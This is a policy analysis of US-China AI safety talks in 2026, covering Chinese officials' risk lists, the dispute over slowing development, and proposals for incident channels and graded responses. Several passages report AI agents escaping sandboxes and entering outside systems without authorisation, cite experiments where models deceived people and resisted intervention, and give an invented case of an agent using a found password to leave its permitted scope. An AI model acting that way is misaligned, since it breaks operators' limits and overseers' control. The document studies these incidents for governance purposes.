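Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, expected little from such proposals. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists using AI, and sees safety talks as a way to get more American technology. He says that Washington sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva meeting, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He adds that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that nobody could verify an agreement limiting AI.

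McGuire would restrict the dialogue to safety and tighten export controls at the same time. He believes this could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 to 24 months. China would then have more reason to accept an agreement that also put modest limits on American AI, and would probably comply for fear that the United States would catch it cheating.

Other accounts partly support his description of Geneva. Geopolitechs reports that the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation. According to its article on Mythos, many on the American side were not particularly satisfied with the meeting, and some complained privately that it had not dealt seriously with frontier risks. But Beijing did include technical agencies, as its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator also took part. In 2026 the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance expected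 the new dialogue to lean towards trade and export controls, because trade officials were arranging it. That suggests McGuire's separation of safety from chips would be hard to maintain, though Washington had helped mix the two by putting its treasury secretary in charge.

The Cold War does not clearly support his strategy either. He points out that Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States was then well ahead in nuclear weapons, so unequal powers can reach agreements. But the two countries agreed to limit their main strategic weapons only in 1972, after they had reached rough parity. This history offers some hope for an incident channel like Qi's, but less reason to expect that a wider gap would make China accept limits on its most capable AI.

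There is also some evidence of Chinese interest in safety for its own sake. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), three American specialists who visited Shanghai and Beijing in April to discuss loss of control, report in *Ahead of Beijing* that they met officials, researchers and people from industry and found a basis for structured dialogue. Their hosts were probably among the people in China most interested in the subject, and the visitors went to argue for cooperation, so their report does not settle what China's leaders want. It does suggest that the Chinese side is willing to discuss more than chips.

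Chinese observers also doubt American motives. According to Geopolitechs, some believe that Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small and turns to pressure when it is large. McGuire's article would confirm their suspicion, since he recommends increasing the lead first and negotiating a firm agreement later. Chinese experts also fear that joint testing could be used to spy on their companies, especially if inspectors could examine a model's weights and training data. And they doubt that a future president or Congress would honour an agreement.

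Their concern about fairness has some basis. Bessent said that American companies had cooperated with the government on safety entirely voluntarily, so Washington would be asking China for assurances it had not legally required of its own companies. But American experts have proposed working together on testing methods and risk standards without sharing models or sensitive technical details. That would avoid the most intrusive inspections, though each side would have to take more of the other's results on trust.

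Either government could want both safety and an advantage, so evidence of competition does not prove bad faith. If China were willing to discuss an incident involving one of its own models, that would be some evidence of good faith, particularly if it did not ask for chips in return. A serious American offer would apply the same tests to American models and give China comparable information about the results. CISS's podcast *Between Rivalry and Risks* (2026) discussed chip controls and nuclear command together during Trump's visit, so raising chips should not count as proof that a Chinese expert is insincere about safety.

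Actions that require a government to give something up would be more convincing. If Amodei's estimate is right, Chinese companies will have models comparable to Mythos between October 2026 and April 2027. Beijing could require them to keep the weights private, even though open models have helped them win users abroad. A company might also keep its weights private to earn more money, so outsiders would need to know that the government had required it. The comparable step for Washington would be a binding rule that delayed the release of a dangerous American model while Chinese competitors were catching up.

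## The state security minister's warning and the dispute over slowing down, July to September 2026

Xi Jinping publicly raised the danger of losing control of AI on 17 July 2026, two months after he and Donald Trump had agreed to start a dialogue on the technology. Li Yan of CICIR had warned of both this danger and strategic misjudgment between great powers the previous autumn, and CICIR had warned of loss of control again in its May essay. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his own list of AI risks. It began with threats to China's political security and did not include loss of control, although CICIR is affiliated with his ministry.

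### What Xi meant by loss of control

Xi gave a speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary on the speech, he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and said it was all the more urgent to improve measures to prevent loss of control (失控). He said AI should be a tool that people can trust and should always remain under human control, and he called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to ensure this.

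Until then, outsiders knew Xi's views on AI mostly from summaries of closed Politburo sessions. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had given a similar warning in January, but about future technologies in general.

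Arcesati does not think the speech shows that China's leaders worry about misalignment the way Western safety researchers do. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable" (可控), by which they may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal defined human control broadly, to include preserving people's judgment and power. But Arcesati sees one hint of a more technical worry in Xi's distinction between the risks inherent in AI and secondary ones, which could mean that he is concerned about flaws in the models themselves.

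In two *People's Daily* articles that August, Chinese scholars interpreted the phrase "human control" very differently. Chen Zhimin (2026), in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, takes it to mean that algorithms must not replace people's value judgments and that nobody should use the technology to manipulate society. By this definition, an AI system could obey every instruction and still not be under human control, for instance if judges signed whatever rulings it drafted.

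Xue Lan and Chen Ying (2026), in *以丰富国际公共产品供给引领人工智能全球治理*, come much closer to describing misalignment. They warn of severe and unpredictable consequences if a system's goals depart from human intentions and people cannot step in to control it. They add that in experiments, mostly simulations, AI systems have deceived people, avoided intervention and tried to protect themselves. Xue and Chen Ying require both conditions, whereas the CISS glossary counts either one, so their wording would exclude an obedient agent that nobody can supervise. Chen Zhimin's broader reading covers some of these cases, because he cares about who makes the decision even when the system works.

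Arcesati is therefore right to be cautious about Xi's speech, but misalignment is a concern in China as well as the West. Scholars were explaining misalignment in the Party's main newspaper within five weeks of the speech.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, suggests in the same forum that Chinese leaders treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind. She thinks they take it more seriously now that those models are approaching the frontier, but leaves open whether they do so out of conviction or opportunism. China still places only modest requirements on the models themselves. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish, even though Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI. Those rules would be better evidence of what he meant than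 the speech is. They would address misalignment if they required tests of whether a model deceives its operators, not only of whether it repeats forbidden political content.

### How the internet regulator used the agent incidents

In 2026, AI agents being tested at American companies escaped their test environments and accessed outside systems without authorisation. Chinese models can do similar things. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

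On 1 September the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) used the incidents to support a new list of five AI risks. Wang Lihong, deputy head of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, presented the list at a press conference for China's annual cybersecurity week, as Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reported. The Global Times gave a fuller account in English:

- **Inherent flaws.** Engineers find it hard to trace and correct mistakes in opaque algorithms, and a small change in the input can produce a wrong answer. This limits the use of AI where errors are costly.
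- **Control of models.** Frontier models can find software flaws well enough to upset the usual logic of cyber defence. Some have also bypassed sandboxes during safety tests and entered real systems outside.
- **Agents.** Programs such as OpenClaw can run commands and open files across a network, so an attacker who takes one over gains the same access.
- **Misuse.** People can use AI to spread harmful content or to do unethical research in biology and genetics. Wang also mentioned falling demand for some kinds of labour.
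- **Technological hegemony.** Some countries use export controls to block supply chains, publish misleading tests to discredit other countries' models, and promote their own values through training data.

Wang said the incidents had highlighted the risk of advanced models losing control. Ten months earlier, CAICT had given loss of control a medium-low priority because the danger seemed remote. A model that enters a stranger's computer during a test has gone beyond what its operators allowed, though this is far less serious than taking over the world. Such incidents make it hard to keep treating all loss of control as a problem for the age of AGI.

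Her second heading combines two problems that need different solutions. A model skilled at finding software flaws is dangerous even if it follows instructions, because a criminal may be giving them, and the best defence is to repair the software quickly. A model that leaves its sandbox needs stronger containment and closer supervision. The incidents involved both problems, since an agent needs skill to break out, but patching every known flaw would not explain why the agent had tried.

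The complaint about misleading tests could hinder the dialogue with the United States. Wang gave no example in the *Global Times* account, so it is unclear which tests she meant. In May, Xiao Qian of CISS had proposed exchanges on safety testing, and such exchanges will produce unflattering results for both countries. If Chinese officials came to regard a foreign finding like the one about Kimi K3 as an attempt to discredit a Chinese company, they would have little reason to share their own results.

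### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's article appeared on 13 September on the WeChat account of *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine. Its title, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, calls for a strong security barrier around AI and orderly development of the technology. Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry between major powers. He sets out eight aspects of Xi's thinking on AI, then turns to the dangers.

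The finance website JRJ published the risks in Chinese in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). Chen's order is as follows:

1. **Political security.** More than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026. Hostile forces use fake videos, generated text and automated commenters to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, which directly threatens China's political system and ideology.
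2. **Cyberattacks.** Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which AI attacks and defends automatically. Some countries and organisations can now find flaws in large numbers and link them into a complete attack, which endangers the systems that China's essential services depend on.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect secrets and build profiles of people. Some Chinese users send sensitive data abroad by using foreign AI products, and open-source agents such as "lobster", the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, can let outsiders take over a device.
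4. **Monopoly.** Certain countries claim to be protecting national security when they restrict technology, dominate industry standards and build closed-source products. This holds other countries back and splits the global supply chain.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can reinforce prejudice, it is hard to say who is responsible for an automated decision, and the law keeps falling behind.
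6. **War.** The side whose algorithms perceive, judge and strike most precisely will hold the initiative. Chen says that in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, AI was moving from a supporting part to a key one.

Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either American model against China. Chen's worry about what such models can do is still reasonable. Dima (2026) reports in *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* that researchers in California had just revealed a hacking tool that could take over millions of accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging app.

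A dispute between two AI companies suggests that the danger of leaks is also real, though it differs somewhat from the one Chen describes. Dima reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot of passing its users' requests to Claude, including Chinese military surveillance images and confidential material from Chinese technology companies. If the accusation is true, even people who took care to choose a Chinese product had their data sent to an American company, and a public warning against foreign AI would not have helped them.

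Chen objects to closed-source AI products because they exclude other countries, and to open-source agents because attackers can exploit them. Both objections have some merit, but together they leave it unclear how he thinks a company should release a model as good at hacking as Mythos. Making such a model open source would weaken the American monopoly he describes, but it would also make the cyberattacks he fears easier.

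### The control system he proposes

Chen wants China to build a system for preventing and controlling AI risks, and lists seven kinds of measures. The first is to uphold the Party's leadership over the internet and data, according to UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*. He also wants government departments to work together so that AI security becomes part of their work in other important fields.

His most concrete proposal is a supervision platform that would monitor AI risks and give early warning. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险：系统影响政治安全环境* adds that he wants companies and government departments to receive regular guidance on risks. He also calls for more research on chips, development frameworks and application software, and for shared pools of data and computing networks. The remaining measures are better laws, new forms of public education and more international cooperation.

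China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the laws would cover research, development, application and oversight, and that Chen wants stronger security reviews. He says China will oppose "hegemonism and technological barriers" and work for fair and open international rules.

A monitoring platform could be useful against loss of control, though Chen does not propose it for that purpose. If companies had to report when an agent tried to leave its test environment, officials could notice a pattern that no single company would see. But officials would have to ask for that information, because a platform used mainly to find political rumours and leaked documents would miss an agent copying itself to another server.

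The measures serve development as much as safety. Better chips would make China less dependent on the United States, but they would also let Chinese companies train more powerful models, which could be harder to control. Chen treats technological self-reliance as part of security. That makes sense if the main danger is a foreign state, but self-reliance helps much less if the danger comes from the AI system itself.

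### How his concerns differ from Li Yan's

Much of Chen's article resembles Li Yan's case against the United States. His first risk corresponds to her complaint about cognitive warfare through AI models, and his fourth to her later complaint that an "exclusive AI club" was keeping Mythos from others. His six risks include neither of the two dangers she named in 2025.

Li's worry about war was misjudgment between rivals who lack ways to manage a crisis. Chen writes about gaining the initiative through better algorithms. Commanders who follow his reasoning will want AI that finds and strikes targets faster, and so will the other side, leaving both with less time to check whether an alarm is real.

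Chen comes closest to discussing loss of control in his remarks on automated decisions and hijacked agents. Both concern people, either officials who cannot assign responsibility or intruders who take over a device. He does not describe a system that departs from its instructions by itself.

Other parts of the government publicly came closer to Li's position that September. Wang of the CAC, the internet regulator, had just named loss of control as a risk. Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, urged governments to be careful with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, The Straits Times reported. Wang and Sun each supported one of Li's warnings, but the state security minister, to whom her institute is tied, included neither in his list.

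That does not prove that Chen rejects them. His ministry catches spies and protects the Party, so he naturally wrote about spies and threats to the Party in a magazine for the officials who regulate China's internet. Political security also comes first in Xi's general doctrine of national security, and a minister of state security would be unlikely to put it anywhere else, so the order of the list reflects convention as well as Chen's judgment about AI. He did repeat language from Xi's Shanghai speech, according to *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Halter, 2026).

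The article gives some reason to doubt that CICIR simply publishes its ministry's view. In May, CICIR's specialists on the United States attributed dangers in five fields to loss of control. Four months later, Chen covered some of the same fields but presented hostile states and malicious people as the main source of harm. CICIR may have some freedom to choose its own subjects, or the ministry may leave the argument for cooperation to its researchers while the minister speaks about enemies. The published texts are consistent with either explanation.

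Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*, which relays a *New York Times* report, quotes a stronger interpretation from Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University. Gao thinks Chen was drawing a red line before Xi's planned meeting with Trump in Washington on 24 September. He thinks that China will never trade control over its data or its political security for an international safety agreement, and that it approaches the talks as a contest.

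Gao is probably right about political security, which no Chinese government would knowingly give up. But many safety measures would not threaten it. For example, an official could tell Washington that an AI agent had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, and doing so would not require China to hand over citizens' data or relax censorship. Inspecting a model's training data would be much more sensitive, and Chen's article is a fair indication of how the ministry would react to that.

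The article is also in tension with Xi's complaint about the United States. In Shanghai, Xi said that countries should oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI. Two months later, his minister applied the concept to rumours, hacking, trade, social policy and war. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because Xi was objecting to measures that put one country's security above another's. But an American official could also argue that AI affects everything from elections to the battlefield to justify keeping chips from China.

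### The dispute over slowing down

The day before Chen's article appeared, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development. He described the current pace as reckless and said people needed time to understand the risks of new capabilities, Agence France-Presse reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him. In his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

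According to a headline in *The Straits Times*, the *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's calls as a "Cold War" tactic. Rao (2026) reported that Beijing had issued warnings about AI but rejected US calls to slow its development. Halter's impression was that Chinese technology bosses and leaders had mostly stayed quiet about the runaway pace of development.

Chen's article is poor evidence either way. Agence France-Presse noted that he does not discuss existential risk or the need to slow down, but he had probably finished writing before Amodei published his essay. etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026) says that the article also ran in the magazine's eighth issue of the year, and articles for printed magazines are rarely written in a day.

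Chinese critics of a slowdown might think that AI should develop as fast as possible because its benefits are too great to delay. Or they might accept the need for caution but suspect that the United States wants to keep China behind. The phrase "Cold War" suggests the second objection, since Cold War tactics are aimed at a rival.

Official policy gives some support to the first objection. Chen's article treats innovation as the main driving force and security as the minimum requirement. Xi's image of the horse implies that safeguards should keep up with AI, not that AI should wait for them. The State Council also wants to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation under its 2025 "AI Plus" plan, which Cowhig summarises.

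But a slowdown in frontier development might not do much harm to that plan. A hospital can learn to use an existing model even if nobody is training a more powerful one. Lu of CISS had described this wide use of AI as the Chinese path, and reliance on ever more capable models as the American one. If he is right, a pause in training would hurt China less than the United States, as long as Chinese companies could still get the chips to run their existing models.

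The suspicion about motives is harder to answer, because even an equal slowdown could favour the leader. American companies may be eight months ahead, the figure Chris McGuire used in his advice on the talks.

| What happens | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| Both countries stop training for six months | 8 months |
| Only American companies stop for six months | 2 months |
| Only Chinese companies stop for six months | 14 months |
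| Both agree on a ceiling and stop when they reach it | None, once Chinese companies reach the ceiling |

The first arrangement treats both countries alike but leaves China as far behind as before, so Beijing could refuse it even if it did not want to race. A ceiling on capability would be more attractive to China, because its companies could catch up while American companies waited. Washington would find a ceiling hard to accept for the same reason. Trump brushed off warnings of doom to protect the American lead, according to another Straits Times headline. A ceiling also requires trusted tests of when a model has reached it, and Wang's complaint about misleading tests shows how quickly the two sides could disagree about the results.

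American policy gives Chinese critics a reason to suspect that the restraint would be one-sided. McGuire, for example, had recommended tightening export controls during the safety talks. Amodei's proposal for global cooperation does not have to work that way, but a Chinese official would want to know whether chip restrictions would ease or tighten during a slowdown. If they tightened, Chinese companies would have to slow down more than American ones, regardless of the agreement's terms.

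There is still a case for caution. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has warned of a superintelligence that sees humans as humans see ants. If China built such a system, it would be no safer for people in China than an American one, so his warning gives both countries a reason not to build one, whichever is ahead. Zhou Hui, the legal scholar at CASS, had already suggested that the State Council should be able to suspend the development of high-risk AI. Because he is a Chinese scholar writing about Chinese law, his proposal makes it hard to dismiss every form of slowing down as an American tactic.

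China's approach also partly overlaps with Amodei's idea of placing evaluators inside companies. China has not proposed embedded monitors, The Straits Times notes, but its standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments and include a role for independent researchers in testing open models. Such checks could go ahead without an agreement on how fast to develop AI, and would give both governments better evidence about when a slowdown was necessary. However, an evaluator whom a company hires and pays is less independent than one it cannot dismiss.

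CICIR's earlier work can support either side of the dispute. If its 2024 warning about a permanent lead is right, China has more to gain than the United States from a halt before AI can improve itself. If Li Yan is right that the contest will be long, a temporary pause would set either country back less. Neither argument establishes what would justify a slowdown or who would have to slow first. Liu Chong, who heads CICIR's Centre for Sci-Tech and Strategic Studies, has discussed when training should slow as part of the discussion about the new dialogue.

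## Proposals for the US-China AI dialogue, September to December 2026

In late September 2026, the Chinese and American governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but they did not say publicly what would count as one. Liu Chong of CICIR addressed that question in a 28 September article. He opposed a single fixed red line and wanted the two countries to agree on levels of response that change with the risk. Xiao Qian of CISS had published her own plan for the dialogue on 3 September. Either proposal would need officials who can both judge a technical report and act on it, and neither government has yet brought those abilities together in one office.

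### What the September summit created

Trump and Xi agreed in May to start an AI dialogue, and its first meeting took place in September as part of a round of trade talks in the United States. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that follow-up would also go through the trade talks.

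In May, Bessent spoke publicly only about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. By 21 September the agenda had grown. *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (Sing Tao Daily, 2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on a formal channel that included an emergency hotline, and that they wanted a common view of the main risks, including out-of-control agents (失控智能體).

Trump and Xi confirmed the incident channel and the dialogue when they met at the White House a few days later. The next exchange was due by November, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

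The two governments used different terms for AI when describing the dialogue. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence", according to Reuters, but it did not adopt the term, and in November Xi was still speaking of artificial intelligence.

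Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, while Trump uses it for AI in general. The difference could matter in a written agreement. Under the researchers' definition, a promise to report incidents involving superintelligence might not cover an ordinary AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, while under Trump's it could cover a faulty chatbot. Each side can keep its preferred term if the agreement also specifies which systems and events it covers.

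They do not seem to have done so. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### Liu Chong's three questions

Liu's alternative to one red line is to agree on "risk changes and response levels". The phrase suggests that officials would watch how a danger is developing and take stronger measures as it grows. For this they need shared terms, and Liu wants the terms to answer three questions:

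- What kind of autonomy is dangerous?
- When does an AI system's behaviour become a security incident?
- When should developers slow or stop training?

The first question is hard to answer because autonomy comes in degrees. An agent that books meeting rooms without asking anyone is autonomous but harmless. It becomes more worrying if it can also spend money, write and run its own programs, or work for days before anybody checks on it. The CISS-Brookings teams could not agree on what autonomy is, so officials might do better to list the permissions that make an agent dangerous instead.

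The incident channel cannot work well without an answer to the second question. A very low threshold will produce so many warnings that officials stop reading them carefully, while a very high one may delay the first warning until after the damage has occurred.

The third question is the most contentious. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that on 8 September Bessent rejected a pause in AI development because "the Chinese won't pause". Liu's question is some evidence against that assumption, since it comes from an institute under the Ministry of State Security and presupposes that training should sometimes stop. But agreeing that a danger would justify stopping is much easier than stopping when the danger comes, and Liu cannot commit any Chinese company to stop.

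OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had hacked outside organisations. They paused training and, according to the Center for American Progress, largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards. Each company decided for itself when the danger justified a pause and when it was safe to resume. If the governments agreed on levels of response, a company under pressure from competitors would have less freedom to decide that a problem was minor.

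### An illustration: an agent that exceeds its scope

This case and the rules applied to it are invented. A company asks an agent to look for security flaws in a copy of a hospital's booking system and forbids it to touch anything else. The agent finds a password in a forgotten file and uses it to log in to a machine outside the copy.

A fixed red line agreed by the two governments might, for example, bar AI systems from entering a computer without authorisation. If a system did so, its developer would have to stop training the model, and the developer's government would have to notify the other government. Under a graded scheme, the required response would depend on what happened after the system entered the computer.

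| What happened | Fixed red line | Graded scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The agent entered another test machine at the same company, and engineers stopped it within a minute | Stop training and notify the other government | Record the event, repair the test and run it again |
| It entered the company's live customer database | The same | Suspend the tests, report to the company's own government and slow training until engineers find the cause |
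| It entered a hospital's network in the other country and kept working after engineers tried to shut it down | The same | Stop training, warn the other government at once and resume only after an outside review |

The fixed line gives a sensible result in the third row. In the first row, it would halt an expensive training run and alarm a foreign government because the agent had a minute's access to a test machine. Engineers who expected that penalty might search less carefully for unauthorised logins, or define the authorised area so broadly that the agent could hardly leave it.

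A scheme that follows changes in risk could also rank the same kind of event differently over time. If last year's model logged in to a system with an exposed password, and this year's model did so by finding an unknown flaw and writing its own attack, the second login should rank higher even if neither did any damage, because the second model could break out of many more environments.

### Where each approach fails

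A fixed limit becomes outdated, especially one based on what a model can do. In 2024, two governments might reasonably have banned any model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Claude Mythos Preview could do that by April 2026. The governments would then have had to withdraw a model that was also useful for defence or ignore their own rule, which would make it easier to ignore the next one. A much higher limit would have avoided this problem, but it would not have restricted anyone in the meantime.

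Limits on what people allow AI to do last longer. Both countries accepted in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that principle will make as much sense for a model ten times as capable. A fixed limit also helps in a crisis, when a frightened official may be tempted to understate an event's seriousness. Liu's argument is therefore strong against a single line for all of AI, but weaker against a few firm bans on acts that neither government would want to excuse.

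Graded schemes are likely to cause disputes about the grade. In the hypothetical case, the developer would have good reason to describe the incident in the third row as a badly configured test, while the country with the hospital might call it an attack. Governments will also be tempted to grade their own companies' incidents low and the other side's high. Such a dispute might begin with a complaint like Wang Lihong's about misleading tests.

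It would help to base the levels on facts rather than words like "serious". The relevant facts are whose computer the agent entered, what it took and whether it stopped when ordered to. The other government can check some of these itself. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital would have its own records, so its government would not have to rely on the developer's account. But a foreign government can see almost nothing of what happens inside a laboratory. A graded scheme is therefore easiest to verify once an incident has crossed a border, and hardest to verify when one side wants to know whether the other has really slowed its training. Answering Liu's third question would require some form of inspection, or at least outside auditors whom both governments trusted, and an alert channel provides neither.

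Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework introduced a risk grading system, and calls it the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks. American officials could ask how that system would rank a real event, such as Kimi K3's escape from its sandbox in Britain. The answer would show whether Beijing was willing to apply its own levels to a Chinese company.

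### Whether disclosure would be reciprocal

Liu also wants American companies to disclose first. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, had made a similar demand around the start of September, in a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the talks. CCTV wanted the two sides to distinguish real security threats from technological competition. It also said that if the United States wanted to talk about rules, it had to show that those rules bound American companies. The companies, it said, should submit to investigation and outside audits before Washington asked China to restrict models or disclose risks.

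It makes sense for American companies to go first, because the best-known incidents involved their models and their engineers have the records. Some Americans also favour going first. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the United States can influence China by honestly showing what it observes and how it responds. The Center for American Progress suggested opening the September talks with a technical briefing on OpenAI's July incident and letting the Chinese ask questions.

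The demand that American companies disclose first is reciprocal, however, only if Chinese companies must then disclose the same things by a known date. Without such a date, China could receive detailed accounts of how the most advanced American models fail and keep asking for more before offering anything. Those accounts would be useful to competitors as well as safety engineers. A staged exchange would be fairer. An American company would report one incident, a Chinese company would report a comparable one within a month, and neither side would move on to more sensitive material until both had reported.

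The CCTV post also understated what American companies already have to do. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their incidents, and state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI. An Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier models from January 2028. The Center for American Progress concluded that the broadcaster's second condition was mostly met. It added that Washington had restricted American releases while exempting Chinese open models from its new review system, so Chinese models faced fewer limits in the United States than American ones did. The Chinese complaint still has some force, because the rules of that review system were secret and Chinese officials could not check whether they bound American companies equally.

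Liu's second demand, to limit the power of a few companies to set the rules, continues Li Yan's complaint about an "exclusive AI club" and Chen Yixin's about monopoly. A company that helps to write the incident scale may well choose levels that spare its own products, so governments should not leave the job to OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Alibaba. But governments need the companies' help, because their staff know most about how the models behave. Companies could supply the evidence and comment publicly on the levels, while people with no stake in a particular model decide on them.

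His third demand, to treat defensive tools as public goods, has the most obvious benefit for both countries. Xiao Qian cites a case in which sharing worked. When an OpenAI agent got into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped to contain it. If hospitals in each country could use the other's best tools to repair their software, criminals would have fewer targets in both.

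Thieves could use many of the same tools, so sharing patches, lists of known flaws and methods of detecting an intruding agent is less risky than publishing a model like Mythos. Sharing research on keeping AI systems under control is safer still. The Center for American Progress wanted both countries to commit to publishing such research. It argued that the United States might gain from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese models would then be less likely to escape control. That argument applies to safety methods but not to tools that can also be used for attacks.

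### Xiao Qian's plan

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes organising the dialogue by the source of the harm, using three categories from the International AI Safety Report.

| Category | What the two governments could do |
|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Agree which critical infrastructure to protect, draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities, make labels on AI-generated content readable in both countries, act together against fraud |
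| Malfunction of advanced systems | Compare methods of testing, report incidents, classify risks, set expectations for testing before release, hold regular meetings of a joint technical group |
| Systemic risks | Cooperate on protecting children, on jobs and on education |

Xiao recommends starting with misuse, which she calls the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, but she also describes systemic risks as perhaps the easiest place to show goodwill. Talks on a systemic risk such as children's use of chatbots would get officials used to working together without discussing anything secret, though they would learn little that could help them in a cyber crisis.

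Xiao's choice of cyberattacks as one of the first subjects is more questionable. Criminals use AI for hacking, but governments can too, and Washington accuses Beijing of breaking into American infrastructure. Any list of forbidden activities would soon raise the question of what each state's own hackers may do. The Asia Society paper suggests that nuclear, biological and similar dangers may be easier to address, because neither government wants third parties to acquire such weapons. Xiao also proposes starting with biological misuse, which seems a safer choice.

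Liu's questions fit mostly into Xiao's second category. Her proposals for classifying risks and reporting incidents would produce much of what Liu's levels require, and the joint technical group could write those levels. Her "negative lists" are closer to the fixed lines Liu argues against, but they concern what people do with AI and would probably go out of date slowly. The two differ most over training. Xiao does not propose that anyone slow down, and she doesn't ask American companies to disclose first. Her plan is therefore easier to accept, but it doesn't cover what to do if testing shows that a model under development is dangerous.

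She is unusually willing to criticise both governments. She writes that Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat. Beijing, she adds, asks for technical talks but has not publicly set out an agenda, so the Americans have shaped most of the agenda. She advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. She also wants researchers to be able to meet, perhaps online or in third countries, without fearing that doing so will make later travel harder.

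Xiao's most practical suggestion is for each relevant agency to name an emergency contact for AI. A full crisis mechanism could grow from these contacts as officials gained experience. They would matter most when an accident looked like an attack. Without a named contact, an official might spend the first hours looking for someone to ask, although having one doesn't guarantee a true answer.

### Who could answer the call

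Xiao and the Asia Society paper both describe an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who can judge a frontier model lack the power to decide what to do about it. The paper lists five functions that a government needs to combine: testing models, reviewing threats to national security, weighing the effects on industry, conducting diplomacy and getting decisions from top leaders. In both countries, different bodies perform these functions.

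On the American side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the largest group of experts in testing frontier models. It cannot stop a release, and companies give it access to their models voluntarily. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. The National Security Agency has more influence, but as a spy agency it is an awkward partner for talks with China. The Energy Department and its nuclear weapons laboratories have run secret tests of Anthropic's models since 2024. Bessent's Treasury leads the dialogue with a small staff and little history of working on AI.

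China's internet regulator controls whether companies may offer generative AI to the public, its industry ministry sets technical standards, and its security ministries have strong cyber expertise. The foreign ministry speaks for China in AI talks but lacks the technical staff to assess a model and the rank to direct the bodies that can. The commerce ministry has more tools, such as export controls, but more powerful agencies can overrule it. China also has no direct equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country at meetings of safety institutes, is a network that does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

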